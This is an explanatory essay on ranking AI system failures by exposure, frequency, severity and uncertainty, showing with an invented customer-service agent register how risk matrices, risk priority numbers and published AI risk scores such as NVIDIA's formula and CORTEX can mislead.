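# Prioritising AI system failures by exposure, frequency, severity and uncertainty

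## What the four inputs mean and how a combined score is built

The team that runs a widely used AI system usually knows of more failures than it can fix, so it has to decide which to work on first. For example, a customer-service agent is a language model that answers customers' questions and can also act for them, such as by issuing a refund. In one week it may misstate the returns policy to thousands of people and delete the records of two.

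Deciding what to fix first is part of risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The decision falls mostly to analysis and evaluation, in which a team estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, then judges the results against criteria it set earlier. A team can rarely fix everything. *Framing Risk* (2023), the first chapter of the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, since some failures will happen anyway and the attempt can waste scarce resources.

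Many teams use a combined score to decide which failures to address first. They rate each failure on a few things, such as how bad it is and how often it happens, multiply or average the ratings into one number or grade, and work down the list from the top. This is quick and produces an order that everyone can see, but it combines several different quantities, often before anyone has written them down in real units.

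### Failure modes, opportunities and the four inputs

A failure mode is one specific way a system goes wrong, defined clearly enough that two people would count the same events. "The agent is unreliable" is too broad to meet this standard. "The agent states a refund period that differs from the published policy" meets or nearly meets it, though the two people would still have to agree on how to count vague answers.

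An opportunity is one occasion when a given failure could happen. It might be an answer, a mile driven, or a tool call (a request from the model to another program, such as a database). The right unit depends on the failure mode. An agent can misstate policy in any answer about it, but can wrongly grant a refund only when somebody has asked for one, so a count of conversations would suit neither failure very well.

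Exposure is the number of opportunities in a stated period, together with who or what could be harmed. A million look-ups of shop opening hours and a million look-ups of home addresses have the same count but very different exposure. Frequency is the share of opportunities on which the failure happens. Severity is how much harm one failure does. Uncertainty is how far the true values of the other three could lie from the estimates, and why. The reason might be that the sample was small, the test only loosely resembled real use, or nobody followed up with the customers who got a bad answer.

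Risk analysts ordinarily keep these four inputs separate. The Society for Risk Analysis' *SRA Glossary* (2020) has separate entries for risk, uncertainty, probability and exposure.

Exposure, frequency and severity do combine into one meaningful quantity, the expected loss:

expected loss = N × p × E[severity given failure]

Here N is the number of opportunities in the period, p is the frequency, and the last term is the mean severity of the failures. N × p is the expected number of failures, and multiplying it by their mean severity gives the expected total harm.

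The words "given failure" in the definition of severity are easy to overlook, but ignoring them makes the expected loss too low. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, two of them are wrong, and each wrong answer costs $2. The mean harm per failure is $2, so the expected loss is 100 × 0.02 × $2 = $4. The mean harm across all 100 answers is $0.04. A team that enters $0.04 as the severity counts the frequency twice and gets an expected loss of 100 × 0.02 × $0.04 = $0.08.

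The formula holds even if failures aren't independent. If wrong answers come in bursts, for example because a bad update to a help page causes errors all afternoon, the expected total stays the same as long as p is the true average share. The bursts change how far a single month can stray from that total. The product doesn't include uncertainty, which affects how much anyone should trust the result, so a dollar figure based on 10,000 tests looks the same as one based on a guess.

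### Scales, grids and the risk priority number

The multiplication above is valid because N, p and the cost in dollars are all on ratio scales. A ratio scale has a true zero and equal units, so twice the number means twice the quantity. An ordinal scale gives only the order. In a running race, finishing times are on a ratio scale, since forty minutes is twice as long as twenty. Finishing places are on an ordinal scale, since the runner in fourth place may have finished only a stride behind the runner in second. The organisers could relabel the places 1, 2, 3, 4 as 1, 5, 6, 40 without losing any information, because the order would stay the same. But relabelling would change any product of these labels, so the size of that product has no fixed meaning.

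Most risk ratings are ordinal. The best known come from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method engineers have used since the 1940s, first for the US military, to list and rank the ways a product can fail. *How to Assess Risk Using FMEA* (2020), a guide from the FMEA software vendor Relyence, sets out the car industry's usual scales. Severity runs from 1 to 10, where a 10 is a failure that makes the vehicle unsafe without warning and a 5 is a comfort function that works less well than it should. Because the scale is ordinal, a 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad.

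The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of ratings for severity, occurrence and detection, each from 1 to 10, so it ranges from 1 to 1,000. The detection rating is higher when a problem is harder to notice, with 10 for a failure that no check would catch. Relyence gives the example of a car battery that goes flat because the driver left the headlights on. It rates severity 5, occurrence 7 and detection 10, so the RPN is 350. Each company decides for itself what counts as a high RPN; Relyence suggests, as an example, looking into anything above 300 and treating anything above 500 as critical.

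The RPN only partly matches the four inputs. It has no term for exposure. It includes detection, which is not one of the four but affects two of them, because a fault that engineers catch in testing never reaches a customer, and a fault that customers don't notice can go on doing damage. The top occurrence rating, 10, is for "new technology/new design with no history", so a rating meant to measure frequency can reflect uncertainty instead.

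A risk matrix is a simpler method, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The cell where a failure lands determines its priority, usually by colour: green for acceptable, yellow for a second look, red for action. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the UK government's National Risk Register, whose compilers plot threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks on one grid. Touzet and colleagues class this as semi-quantitative estimation, meaning that assessors attach numbers to verbal judgements.

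Relyence also describes criticality, an older military calculation that uses quantities with real units instead of ratings. It multiplies a failure rate by operating time, which measures exposure, and by the probability that the failure has a given effect. If a part fails 50 times per million hours and 80% of those failures are in one particular mode, the failure rate for that mode is 40 per million hours. Over 1,000 hours of operation, the expected number of such failures is 0.04. Instead of multiplying by severity, the analyst adds up criticality separately for each of four severity classes, from catastrophic to negligible.

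### Official definitions of risk

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) defines risk as the "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the magnitude of its consequences. For harmful events, it also describes risk as a function of the magnitude of the harm and the likelihood that it occurs. This wording may change because the framework is being revised. NIST says the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but that list does not include the definition of risk.

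The European Union's AI Act uses the same two factors. Point (2) of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the "combination" of how likely harm is to occur and how severe it would be. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an earlier entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, has nearly the same wording, which comes from a 1999 guide for people who write safety standards.

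The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines risk and also covers how to report it. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Under Measure 3.4 of that chapter, these providers estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, which is roughly a risk that comes with the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU market or society. They may express the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The measure's examples include a single word such as "critical", a probability of "unlikely" with a severity of "high", and a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

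None of these texts includes an instruction to multiply the inputs. The words "composite", "function" and "combination" are loose enough to cover an expected loss in dollars, a coloured grid or a single adjective, and the code's list of formats allows all three. A team can therefore keep its inputs separate, as an older tradition in safety engineering explicitly does. Touzet and colleagues recount that Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981 to describe a risk by listing three things side by side: what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

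Exposure and uncertainty are harder to find in the official wording, but both appear elsewhere in the code. The appendices list a model's reach and number of users among the considerations for identifying a risk. Uncertainty is considered later, when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and European Commission guidance under Measure 4.1 calls for a safety margin at that step. The workplace safety standard ISO 45001 includes "exposure" (here a worker's contact with a hazard) in the likelihood term, according to ERA's *Occupational health and safety risk / OH&S risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in organisations, has a widely used definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the probability-and-severity definition for AI safety because it is about preventing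 harm to people.

Leaving out exposure makes "probability of harm" ambiguous unless someone specifies the opportunity for harm and the period. A failure that occurs once in 2,000 sessions is unlikely in any given session, but in a month with 20,000 sessions, the chance of at least one such failure is above 99.99% if the sessions are independent. One assessor could therefore rate the failure "rare" and another "almost certain", with both following the definition.

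### The example register

An invented register of four failures in a company's customer-service agent illustrates the inputs. The company has tested the agent for each failure and put a dollar value on the harm. The law would do little to rank the four, so the company would largely decide which to fix first. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots among the AI applications that present no particular risks and face few rules or none.

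| Failure mode | Opportunities per month | Test evidence | Frequency used | Failures per month | Severity of each | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong policy answer | 5,000,000 answers | 200 wrong in 10,000 tested | 2% | 100,000 | $2 | $200,000 |
| B. Records deleted by mistake | 20,000 sessions | 50 in 100,000 simulated | 0.05% | 10 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| C. Another customer's data shown | 1,000,000 retrievals | 0 in 3,000 tests | 1 in 3,002 | about 333 | $600 | about $200,000 |
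| D. Refund wrongly granted | 5,000 requests | 200 in 1,000 | 20% | 1,000 | $200 | $200,000 |

For A, B and D, the frequency is the failure rate in testing. This is a simplification, most obviously for B, whose 50 deletions all took place in simulation. NIST cautions that risks measured in a laboratory or controlled environment may differ from those that emerge in real use.

C needs an assumption, because no failure has turned up yet. Taking the observed share at face value would make the frequency zero and the expected loss zero, which is a lot to conclude about a million retrievals a month from 3,000 tests. One standard way round this is to begin with a uniform prior, that is, to treat every frequency between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the tests, and then to update on the results. The mean of the updated distribution is

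(failures + 1) / (tests + 2) = 1 / 3,002

or about 0.033%. Multiplied by a million retrievals and $600, that comes to $199,867. The figure leans heavily on the starting assumption. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to frequencies close to 0 or 1 and would put the mean at 1 in 6,002, which halves the loss. Nothing in the test results can settle which of the two is right.

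The failures in the register also differ in who they harm, which the dollar column doesn't show. Wrong policy answers harm the customers who asked. The person whose data appears in failure C may never have written to the agent. A wrongly granted refund costs the company money.

The four failures have the same expected loss, so sorting by that figure gives the team no reason to start with any one of them. The company could save $200,000 a month by preventing a hundred thousand small errors or ten large ones. For failure C, it does not yet know whether there is anything to prevent. The team still has to decide whether equal expected losses call for equal treatment.

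## How one score hides the main driver

Each failure in the example register costs the company about $200,000 a month, so a sound score should rank all four equally. Many teams would rate the failures instead of estimating their cost, for example by sorting each input into five bands. Band 2 starts at 1,000 opportunities a month for exposure, 0.0001 for frequency and $10 for severity. Each later band starts at ten times the previous one, so band 5 starts at 1,000,000 opportunities a month for exposure, 0.1 for frequency and $10,000 for severity. Anything below band 2 goes into band 1, and band 5 has no upper limit.

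| Failure mode | Exposure band | Frequency band | Severity band | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong policy answer | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| B. Records deleted by mistake | 3 | 2 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| C. Another customer's data shown | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| D. Refund wrongly granted | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 | 10 |

Multiplying the bands puts A last and ties the other three. If A's traffic quadruples to 20 million answers a month, the agent gives 400,000 wrong answers and the loss rises to $800,000. But A's exposure was already in the top band, so its score stays at 20 and it still ranks last, behind three failures that each cost a quarter as much.

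Multiplying the bands gives misleading scores because they are roughly logarithms, with each band representing about ten times as much as the one below. Adding logarithms multiplies the quantities behind them, but multiplying logarithms has no such meaning, and in practice it favours failures with even ratings. Bands of 4, 3 and 3 multiply to 36, while bands of 5, 4 and 1 multiply to 20, though both sets add up to 10 and represent the same range of losses. Multiplication therefore moves failures with middling ratings up the list and moves down those with extreme profiles, where somebody might be able to name a main driver.

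Adding the bands works better, since all four failures then score 10. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, is similar. Engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability on logarithmic scales and add the ranks (Krisper, 2021, *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*).

The sum is still very coarse. Bands of 5, 4 and 1 fit a failure with 1,000,000 opportunities a month, a frequency of 1% and a severity of $1, which loses $10,000, but also one with just under 10 million opportunities, just under 10% and just under $10, which loses almost $10 million. Each band spans a factor of nearly ten, so across three inputs the loss can vary by a factor of nearly 1,000. A lead of one or two points therefore doesn't show which of two failures costs more, but a lead of three points does, provided neither failure is in one of the open-ended bands at the top or bottom.

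### Ties and range compression

B, C and D all score 30, but the score doesn't show how they differ or what response each might need. B wipes out the records of ten customers a month, D gives away a thousand refunds, and C may never have happened. The company might respond to B with backups, to D with a stricter check on refunds, and to C with more testing.

Ties like this are common because there are far more combinations of ratings than products. The register's scheme allows 125 combinations but only 30 different products. For the RPN, Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, counts 1,000 combinations and 120 products, with up to 24 combinations sharing the same product. Fifteen of the 1,000 combinations have an RPN of 360. One is a defect that makes a car unsafe without warning, affects about one vehicle in three, and has a moderately high chance of being caught at the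 design stage (10 × 9 × 4). Another is a flaw in fit and finish that also affects about one vehicle in three but that nobody can catch at that stage (4 × 9 × 10). Although the maximum RPN is 1,000, 862 of the 1,000 combinations score below 360.

Bowles (2005), in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, also objects that failures with very different characteristics can have the same RPN. He adds that the scale has gaps and is unevenly sensitive to small changes. For example, no combination of ratings gives an RPN between 900 and 1,000. Raising the detection rating by one point adds 1 to the RPN if severity and occurrence are both 1, but adds 100 if both are 10. A one-point disagreement between two engineers about detection may therefore have little effect on a failure's ranking or move it far up the list.

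What happened to A when its traffic grew is called range compression, which means that quantities far apart get the same rating. It is usually worst in the top band. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 oil-industry papers that recommend and demonstrate risk matrices. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, which presents their work in JPT, describes a matrix whose highest severity band starts at $20 million. A loss of $20 million therefore gets the same rating as one of $50 billion, about the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout. An extra band or two would fix that case, but the middle of the grid has the same problem in a milder form.

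Cox (2008) reports in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A tool for setting priorities should be able to compare most pairs, though the pairs a team cares about may be easier or harder to separate than random ones.

### Rank reversal

When two risks tie, a team can at least see that it needs to look further. It gets no such warning from a rank reversal, in which the smaller risk gets the higher rating. Krisper retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills ten pounds once a week. Under the US military standard MIL-STD-882C, both arguably get the top frequency rating. The one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so it is rated a medium risk, while the ten-pound spill counts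 as marginal or critical and is rated high. But five ounces an hour adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel as the other leak. The ratings miss this because the top frequency band is wide enough to include both 840 spills a week and one.

Some reversals have nothing to do with the failures at all. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that five of their 30 papers scored downwards, so that 1 was the worst rating and a low total meant high priority. This sounds like a harmless convention. Yet if the company turns its own scale round, so that band 5 becomes 1 and band 4 becomes 2, A scores 1 × 2 × 5 = 10 and the other three score 12 each. The lowest number now comes first, so A goes from the bottom of the list to the top. (Sums don't have this problem; all four failures would get 8.)

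The ranking also depends on where the bands begin and end. If the company started severity band 2 at $2 instead of $10, A's score would double to 40 and A would again move from last to first. C has exactly a million retrievals a month, so one fewer would drop it a band and lower its score from 30 to 24. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel tested this more systematically by varying the width of the bands, and according to JPT, small changes in the bands could change the ranking a lot. They also found that most of the papers had coloured their grids inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

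### Low ratings that cancel high ones

Multiplying inputs lets a low value for one offset a high value for another. This is correct for a true expected loss, because a failure that costs $20,000 but happens once a century has a small expected loss. With ratings, the size of the offset depends on how somebody happened to number the scale. A car defect with severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 10 is dangerous and nobody can catch it in advance, but its RPN is only 200, below the level of 300 at which Relyence suggests looking into a failure. The flat battery in Relyence's own example scores 350, which is above that level.

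Krisper objects to the detection rating in particular, because a detectable hazard may get a much lower RPN even though it is no less severe. The objection is fair only when the check comes too late or someone skips it.

In a weighted average, a high score on one factor can still offset a low score on another, and the weights only change by how much. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army matrix that weights likelihood at 0.4 and consequence at 0.6, and notes that the source doesn't justify these weights. An event that is almost certain but negligible scores 2.6, as does one that is unlikely but serious. More fundamentally, Wall objects that likelihood and outcome leave out how much the person in charge wants to avoid each outcome. The weights and colours still reflect an assumption about this, often without anyone having asked that person.

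Wheeler writes the ratings for severity, occurrence and detection side by side as a three-digit SOD code instead of multiplying them, then sorts the codes from highest to lowest. A more severe failure therefore always ranks above a less severe one, whatever their other ratings. One reader of the column pointed out a drawback by asking whether 799 or 811 is the higher risk. The code ranks 811 first, although 799 is only one step less severe and has the highest possible ratings for occurrence and detection. Another reader sorts failures into three classes by severity and uses the RPN only within each class, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

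### Correlated inputs

All of the faults so far come from turning quantities into ratings. Correlation can cause trouble even when every input is in real units.

Suppose the agent answers 1,000 questions a month, half about opening hours and half about billing. It gets 10% of the opening-hours questions wrong at a cost of $1 each, and 1% of the billing questions wrong at a cost of $100 each. The expected loss is 500 × 0.10 × $1 plus 500 × 0.01 × $100, or $550. Using the mean frequency of 5.5% and the mean severity of $50.50 instead gives 1,000 × 0.055 × $50.50 = $2,777.50, about five times the actual expected loss.

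Now swap the costs, so that the questions the agent often gets wrong are also the expensive ones. The expected loss is now $5,005, but the averages haven't changed and still give $2,777.50, which is now too low by almost half. The mean of a product is not in general the product of the means:

mean(p × s) = mean(p) × mean(s) + cov(p, s)

Here p and s are the frequency and severity in each context. The last term, the covariance, is positive when high frequencies go with high severities and negative when they go with low ones. The expected-loss formula avoids the error because it uses the mean severity given failure. In the original example, 55 failures a month cost $550, so the mean is $10 per failure, and 1,000 × 0.055 × $10 gives the correct total of $550. After the swap, the mean is $91 per failure. The team can also calculate the loss in each context separately and add the two, which shows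 how much each context contributes.

Correlation can also run across a whole list of failures, with the common ones mild and the severe ones rare. Cox's best-known result is about such lists. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out his example, which uses a grid with just two bands, low and high, on each side. A failure that is high on both counts is a high risk, one that is low on both is a low risk, and the other two cells are medium. Cox then assumes an exact trade-off:

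frequency = z − severity

Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, the boundary between low and high is 0.5, and z is 0.75. A failure with a frequency of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 falls in a medium cell, and its expected loss is 0.035. A failure with 0.375 on both scales falls in the low cell, but its expected loss is about 0.14. Every failure on the line that falls in a medium cell has an expected loss below 0.125, and every one that falls in the low cell has an expected loss of at least 0.125. Someone who used the grid to compare a medium failure with a low one would therefore be wrong every time, whereas tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time. This is what Cox means by calling matrices "worse than useless" for negatively correlated risks.

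Cox's example is extreme, since real failures don't follow an exact trade-off between frequency and severity. But a matrix can misorder risks even when the two are independent, and correlation can make errors more likely, according to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof. Cox, as quoted by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, says matrices can be very useful when frequency and severity are positively correlated, but that negative correlation may be common. Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation in many, if not most, of the situations where people use matrices, because risk management has already made the serious hazards rarer. Frequency and severity are probably also negatively correlated in an AI system that has been in use for a while, since its team will have dealt first with failures that were both frequent and disastrous.

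Vatanpour and colleagues also tested this concern on real data. They took 12 infections that can spread through donated blood, using frequencies from Canadian public health reports for 1987 to 1996 and their own judgements of severity. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. Range compression was clear, since the "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the matrix did not reverse the order of the low and medium categories. The researchers produced a reversal only by fitting a curve to the data and generating four extra points in a gap where they had no real infections. Two of those points were rated medium, though their calculated risks were far below that of a real virus rated low. They conclude that the problem is real but had limited practical scope in this case. With only 12 infections, it is hard to say whether the same would hold for other sets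 of risks.

Sometimes the inputs affect each other, and then no fixed set of numbers is adequate. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that the department's natural-hazard models, which use the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, were close to the state of the art. It judged the formula inadequate for terrorism because the three terms aren't independent, so a choice that affects one changes the others. In a second 2008 article, Cox criticised the same formula for failing to adjust for correlations.

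The committee accepted that analysts could in principle handle the dependence by estimating each term conditionally on the others and still multiplying, but it did not think they could represent the feedback so simply. Floods have some feedback too, since better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which raises the damage when water gets through. Failure D could easily behave like terrorism in this way. If people learn that one in five undeserved refund requests succeeds, the company should expect more than 5,000 requests next month.

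### Three meanings of "main driver"

Even if the company drops the bands, deals with the correlations and calculates an exact expected loss, the result doesn't identify a main driver. Halving A's traffic, its error rate or the harm from each error would have the same effect, reducing its loss to $100,000. This is true of every failure in the register, because halving any factor in a product halves the product. Taking logarithms doesn't help, because the size of each term in the resulting sum depends on the units. For example, measuring severity in cents instead of dollars adds 2 to its base-10 logarithm without changing the failure.

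To name a main driver, a team has to compare the inputs with something outside the product. One option is distance from a reference, such as last month's figures, a target or the rest of the register. Because the register's values are spread over several powers of ten, a geometric mean is a sensible reference. For four failures, this means multiplying the four values together and taking the fourth root. The register's geometric means are about 149,500 opportunities a month, a frequency of 0.51% and a severity of $263. Dividing each input by its reference gives these ratios:

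| Failure mode | Exposure | Frequency | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong policy answer | 33 | 3.9 | 0.008 |
| B. Records deleted by mistake | 0.13 | 0.10 | 76 |
| C. Another customer's data shown | 6.7 | 0.07 | 2.3 |
| D. Refund wrongly granted | 0.03 | 39 | 0.76 |

A's exposure is 33 times the reference, B's severity is 76 times and D's frequency is 39 times. The ratios in each row multiply to roughly 1 because the expected losses are equal, but the profiles are very different. The main driver also depends on the choice of reference. If the company compared A with human staff who handled the same five million questions and got 0.1% wrong, the exposure ratio would be 1 and the frequency ratio 20, so A's main driver would be frequency.

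The company might instead ask which input it can change most. It can't reduce A's exposure much, because the agent is there to answer customers' questions. But if rewriting a confusing help page would cut the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, that would save $150,000 a month. In this sense A's main driver is frequency, regardless of the table. For B, suppose backups would let staff restore deleted records and reduce the harm from $20,000 to $500. The loss would fall from $200,000 to $5,000, which makes severity the main driver.

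These savings depend on the order of the fixes. Halving B's frequency would save $100,000 a month today but only $2,500 once the backups exist. This is one reason to heed Cox's warning that a team can't allocate money effectively from the categories in a risk matrix. The categories don't include what a fix would cost or how much it would achieve.

A third way to identify the main driver is to find the input that accounts for most of the uncertainty in the expected loss. This matters most for C, whose largest ratio in the table is only 6.7, for exposure. For inputs that are multiplied together, the usual measure of uncertainty is the variance of their logarithms, because these variances add if the errors are independent. Suppose the company knows C's exposure to within 5% and its severity to within a factor of two, each with 95% confidence, and estimates its frequency from no failures in 3,000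 tests and a uniform prior. The variances (using natural logarithms) are about 0.0006 for exposure, 0.13 for severity and 1.64 for frequency, so frequency accounts for roughly 93% of the total. More testing would therefore do more to settle C's place in the list than more precise figures for exposure or severity.

The three meanings of "main driver" can easily point to different factors. "The main driver of A is exposure" is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies which meaning they intend, and a single score can't include that information.

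### The case for keeping scores

Critics of scoring disagree about whether and how teams should still use it. Krisper wants teams to avoid risk matrices and work with ranges and probability distributions in real units. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and only with a careful explanation of the judgements built into them. Vatanpour and colleagues would let teams consider a matrix when making a decision but not base the decision on it. Even Wheeler, who calls the RPN "nonsense squared", defends going through the ratings before production starts, when there are no data yet and the exercise may reveal something people have overlooked. Several readers of his column similarly argued that the exercise is valuable because it gets a team to define its failures and think about their causes, and that the arithmetic is a distraction.

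The defence mainly lacks evidence that scores lead to better decisions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published studies showing that matrices improve risk management and found none. The best experiments test whether people can read a matrix correctly. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online studies in which a total of 2,699 people answered questions about hypothetical flood risks. The harder questions asked them to compare risks, such as which of two had fallen more.

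In the first study, people who saw a standard matrix got 7.60 of the 18 comparison questions right on average, against 7.21 for people who read a short paragraph. The difference was not statistically significant. In the second study, Sutherland and colleagues changed the labels on the scale and told everyone that each step stood for a fivefold increase. People who saw the steps labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 averaged 7.61, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.39. The gain remained when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer by reading the new labels.

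The participants were members of the public looking at one or two risks at a time, so the results may not apply to specialists working with a long register. They do suggest that labelling the bands with real quantities would be a simple improvement for anyone who keeps them. A's exposure is at least a thousand times the minimum for band 2, which is clearer from the label "1,000,000 or more" than from "band 5". People in both studies also slightly preferred reducing a risk's impact to reducing its likelihood, and changing the matrix's design did not alter that.

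A more ambitious defence comes from radiotherapy. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) used RPNs to compare three ways of checking a patient's proton treatment. Experts scored 44 failure modes assuming no such check, then again assuming each check was in place. Checking the machine's log files lowered the total score by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7%, and independent dose recalculation by 8.5%.

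Emert and colleagues accept nearly all the standard criticisms of the RPN, including that its ratings are ordinal, that dissimilar failures can have the same score and that experienced assessors can differ widely. They argue that the RPN can still serve as a proxy for risk, meaning that it should rise when risk rises, under four conditions. Assessors must apply the same scoring rules throughout. Comparisons between methods must start from the same baseline. Conclusions must be based on patterns across many failures, not on the rank of any single one. Statements of uncertainty must be treated as approximate unless a fuller statistical analysis supports them.

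These conditions make the comparison more orderly, but they don't turn the ratings into quantities. Numbering the same scales differently would change all three percentages and might close or reverse the small gap between 40.3% and 34.7%. The large gap between either of those and 8.5% is probably more robust. The conditions also limit what the defence covers. Emert and colleagues compare the same list of failures before and after a change, and a customer-service team could do the same to judge a new safeguard. But the third condition rules out ranking A against B by their individual scores.

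## Combined scores now used for AI systems

AI companies and security researchers have begun to publish combined scores designed for AI systems. These often have more inputs than the RPN, and some include uncertainty, but several of the RPN's faults recur in different forms. This is often because an input measures something other than what its familiar name suggests.

### Equal totals from different hazards

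The chip maker NVIDIA also releases AI models. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out how the company scores the hazards of these models:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is 1 for a very low probability, 2 for low, 3 for medium and 4 for high. The other four ratings have three levels each:

| Rating | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
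|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Transient | Intermittent | Permanent |
| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative | Rapid | Instantaneous |
| Detectability | Easily detectable | Hard to detect | Latent fault |
| Predictability | Localised | Uniform | Random |

Scores range from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4). Simkin and colleagues call the first bracket severity and the second observability.

An assessor could reasonably give three of the failures in the example register the same score:

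| Failure mode | Frequency | Duration + onset | Detectability + predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong policy answer | 4 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1 + 1 | 8 |
| B. Records deleted by mistake | 1 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 8 |
| C. Another customer's data shown | 1 | 1 + 1 | 2 + 2 | 8 |

A reaches 8 because it is common, B because a deletion is instant and permanent, and C because the fault is latent and occurs at random. The equal scores match the equal expected losses in the register only by coincidence. If each deletion cost $200,000 instead of $20,000, B's expected loss would rise to $2 million a month, but its score would still be 8 because the severity bracket has no term for the size of the harm. If A's traffic fell by 90%, its expected loss would drop to $20,000 a month, but its score would also stay at 8 because the formula has no term for exposure. With both changes, B's expected loss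 would be a hundred times A's, and their scores would still be equal.

The formula also limits how much any one factor can change the score. D's frequency of 20% is 400 times B's 0.05%, but moving from the lowest frequency rating to the highest only multiplies the score by four. Changing a hazard from easily detected and localised to latent and random also multiplies the score by four.

The ratings are open to argument too. C gets 1 for duration (intermittent) if the rating applies to the fault, which comes and goes, but 2 (permanent) if it applies to the harm, since nobody can take back data that a stranger has read. Rating the harm raises the score from 8 to 12.

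In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. They wrote that it was "not clear how they arrive at scores for each component" of NVIDIA's formula. They gave NVIDIA 0% on having a precisely defined method for modelling how harm comes about, but 50% on prioritising severe and probable risks, and they commended the company for breaking severity down and adding observability. They assessed only what the companies had published, so NVIDIA's engineers may have more detailed instructions in-house.

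Stelling and colleagues combine their scores on the 65 criteria into a weighted overall percentage for each company. But they also publish the score, supporting quotation and reasoning for every company on every criterion, 780 entries in all, so anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them.

NVIDIA's template for recording an analysis includes an example of a model that spreads disinformation in response to an adversarial prompt. Three controls reduce the risk score from 49 to 5. Blocking toxic prompts lowers the likelihood, rate limiting slows the onset, and a hidden watermark makes the output easier to detect. The scores are hard to check because the template doesn't give the ratings behind them. No combination of ratings produces 49, and the nearest possible scores are 48 and 64.

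If the true figure were 64, these controls could not bring the score below 6.25, because the hazard would still be permanent and random. If it were 48, they could reduce the score to 5 only by lowering frequency from high to very low. The numbers may be placeholders, but printing the ratings would still have revealed the mistake and shown how much of the improvement depended on the prompt filter.

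NVIDIA uses a different rule at an earlier stage, when it decides how much scrutiny a model needs. It rates the intended use, the capabilities and the level of autonomy from 1 to 5 and takes the highest of the three. The register's agent might get 1 for working in retail, 2 for generating text and 5 for acting without anyone's approval. That would put it in category 5, which requires a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee. The average of the three ratings would be 2.7. Taking the highest rating prevents low ratings from offsetting a high one, but it ignores the other two, so an agent rated 5 on all three would also be in category 5.

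### Where a simulated range comes from

NVIDIA's formula has no term for uncertainty. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) objects that fixed scores give a misleading sense of stability, and proposes a scheme that ends with a simulation. It sorts vulnerabilities into 29 groups, based on more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents. A vulnerability's score starts as likelihood times impact. The scheme passes this product through an exponential function intended to make the score risk-averse, then applies five modifiers: contextual sensitivity, governance tier, technical exposure, deployment risk and residual risk.

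"Technical exposure" here covers properties such as how much a model drifts over time, how traceable its behaviour is and how vulnerable it is to attack. It doesn't count the opportunities a system had to fail. An incident database can't supply that count either, because it records failures but not the times people used the system without trouble.

The exponential function may also do less than its description suggests. On scales from 1 to 5, a likelihood of 5 with an impact of 1 has the same product as a likelihood of 1 with an impact of 5, so any function of that product gives the two the same value, however steeply it rises. To give disasters more weight than common nuisances, a scheme has to transform impact before multiplying it by likelihood.

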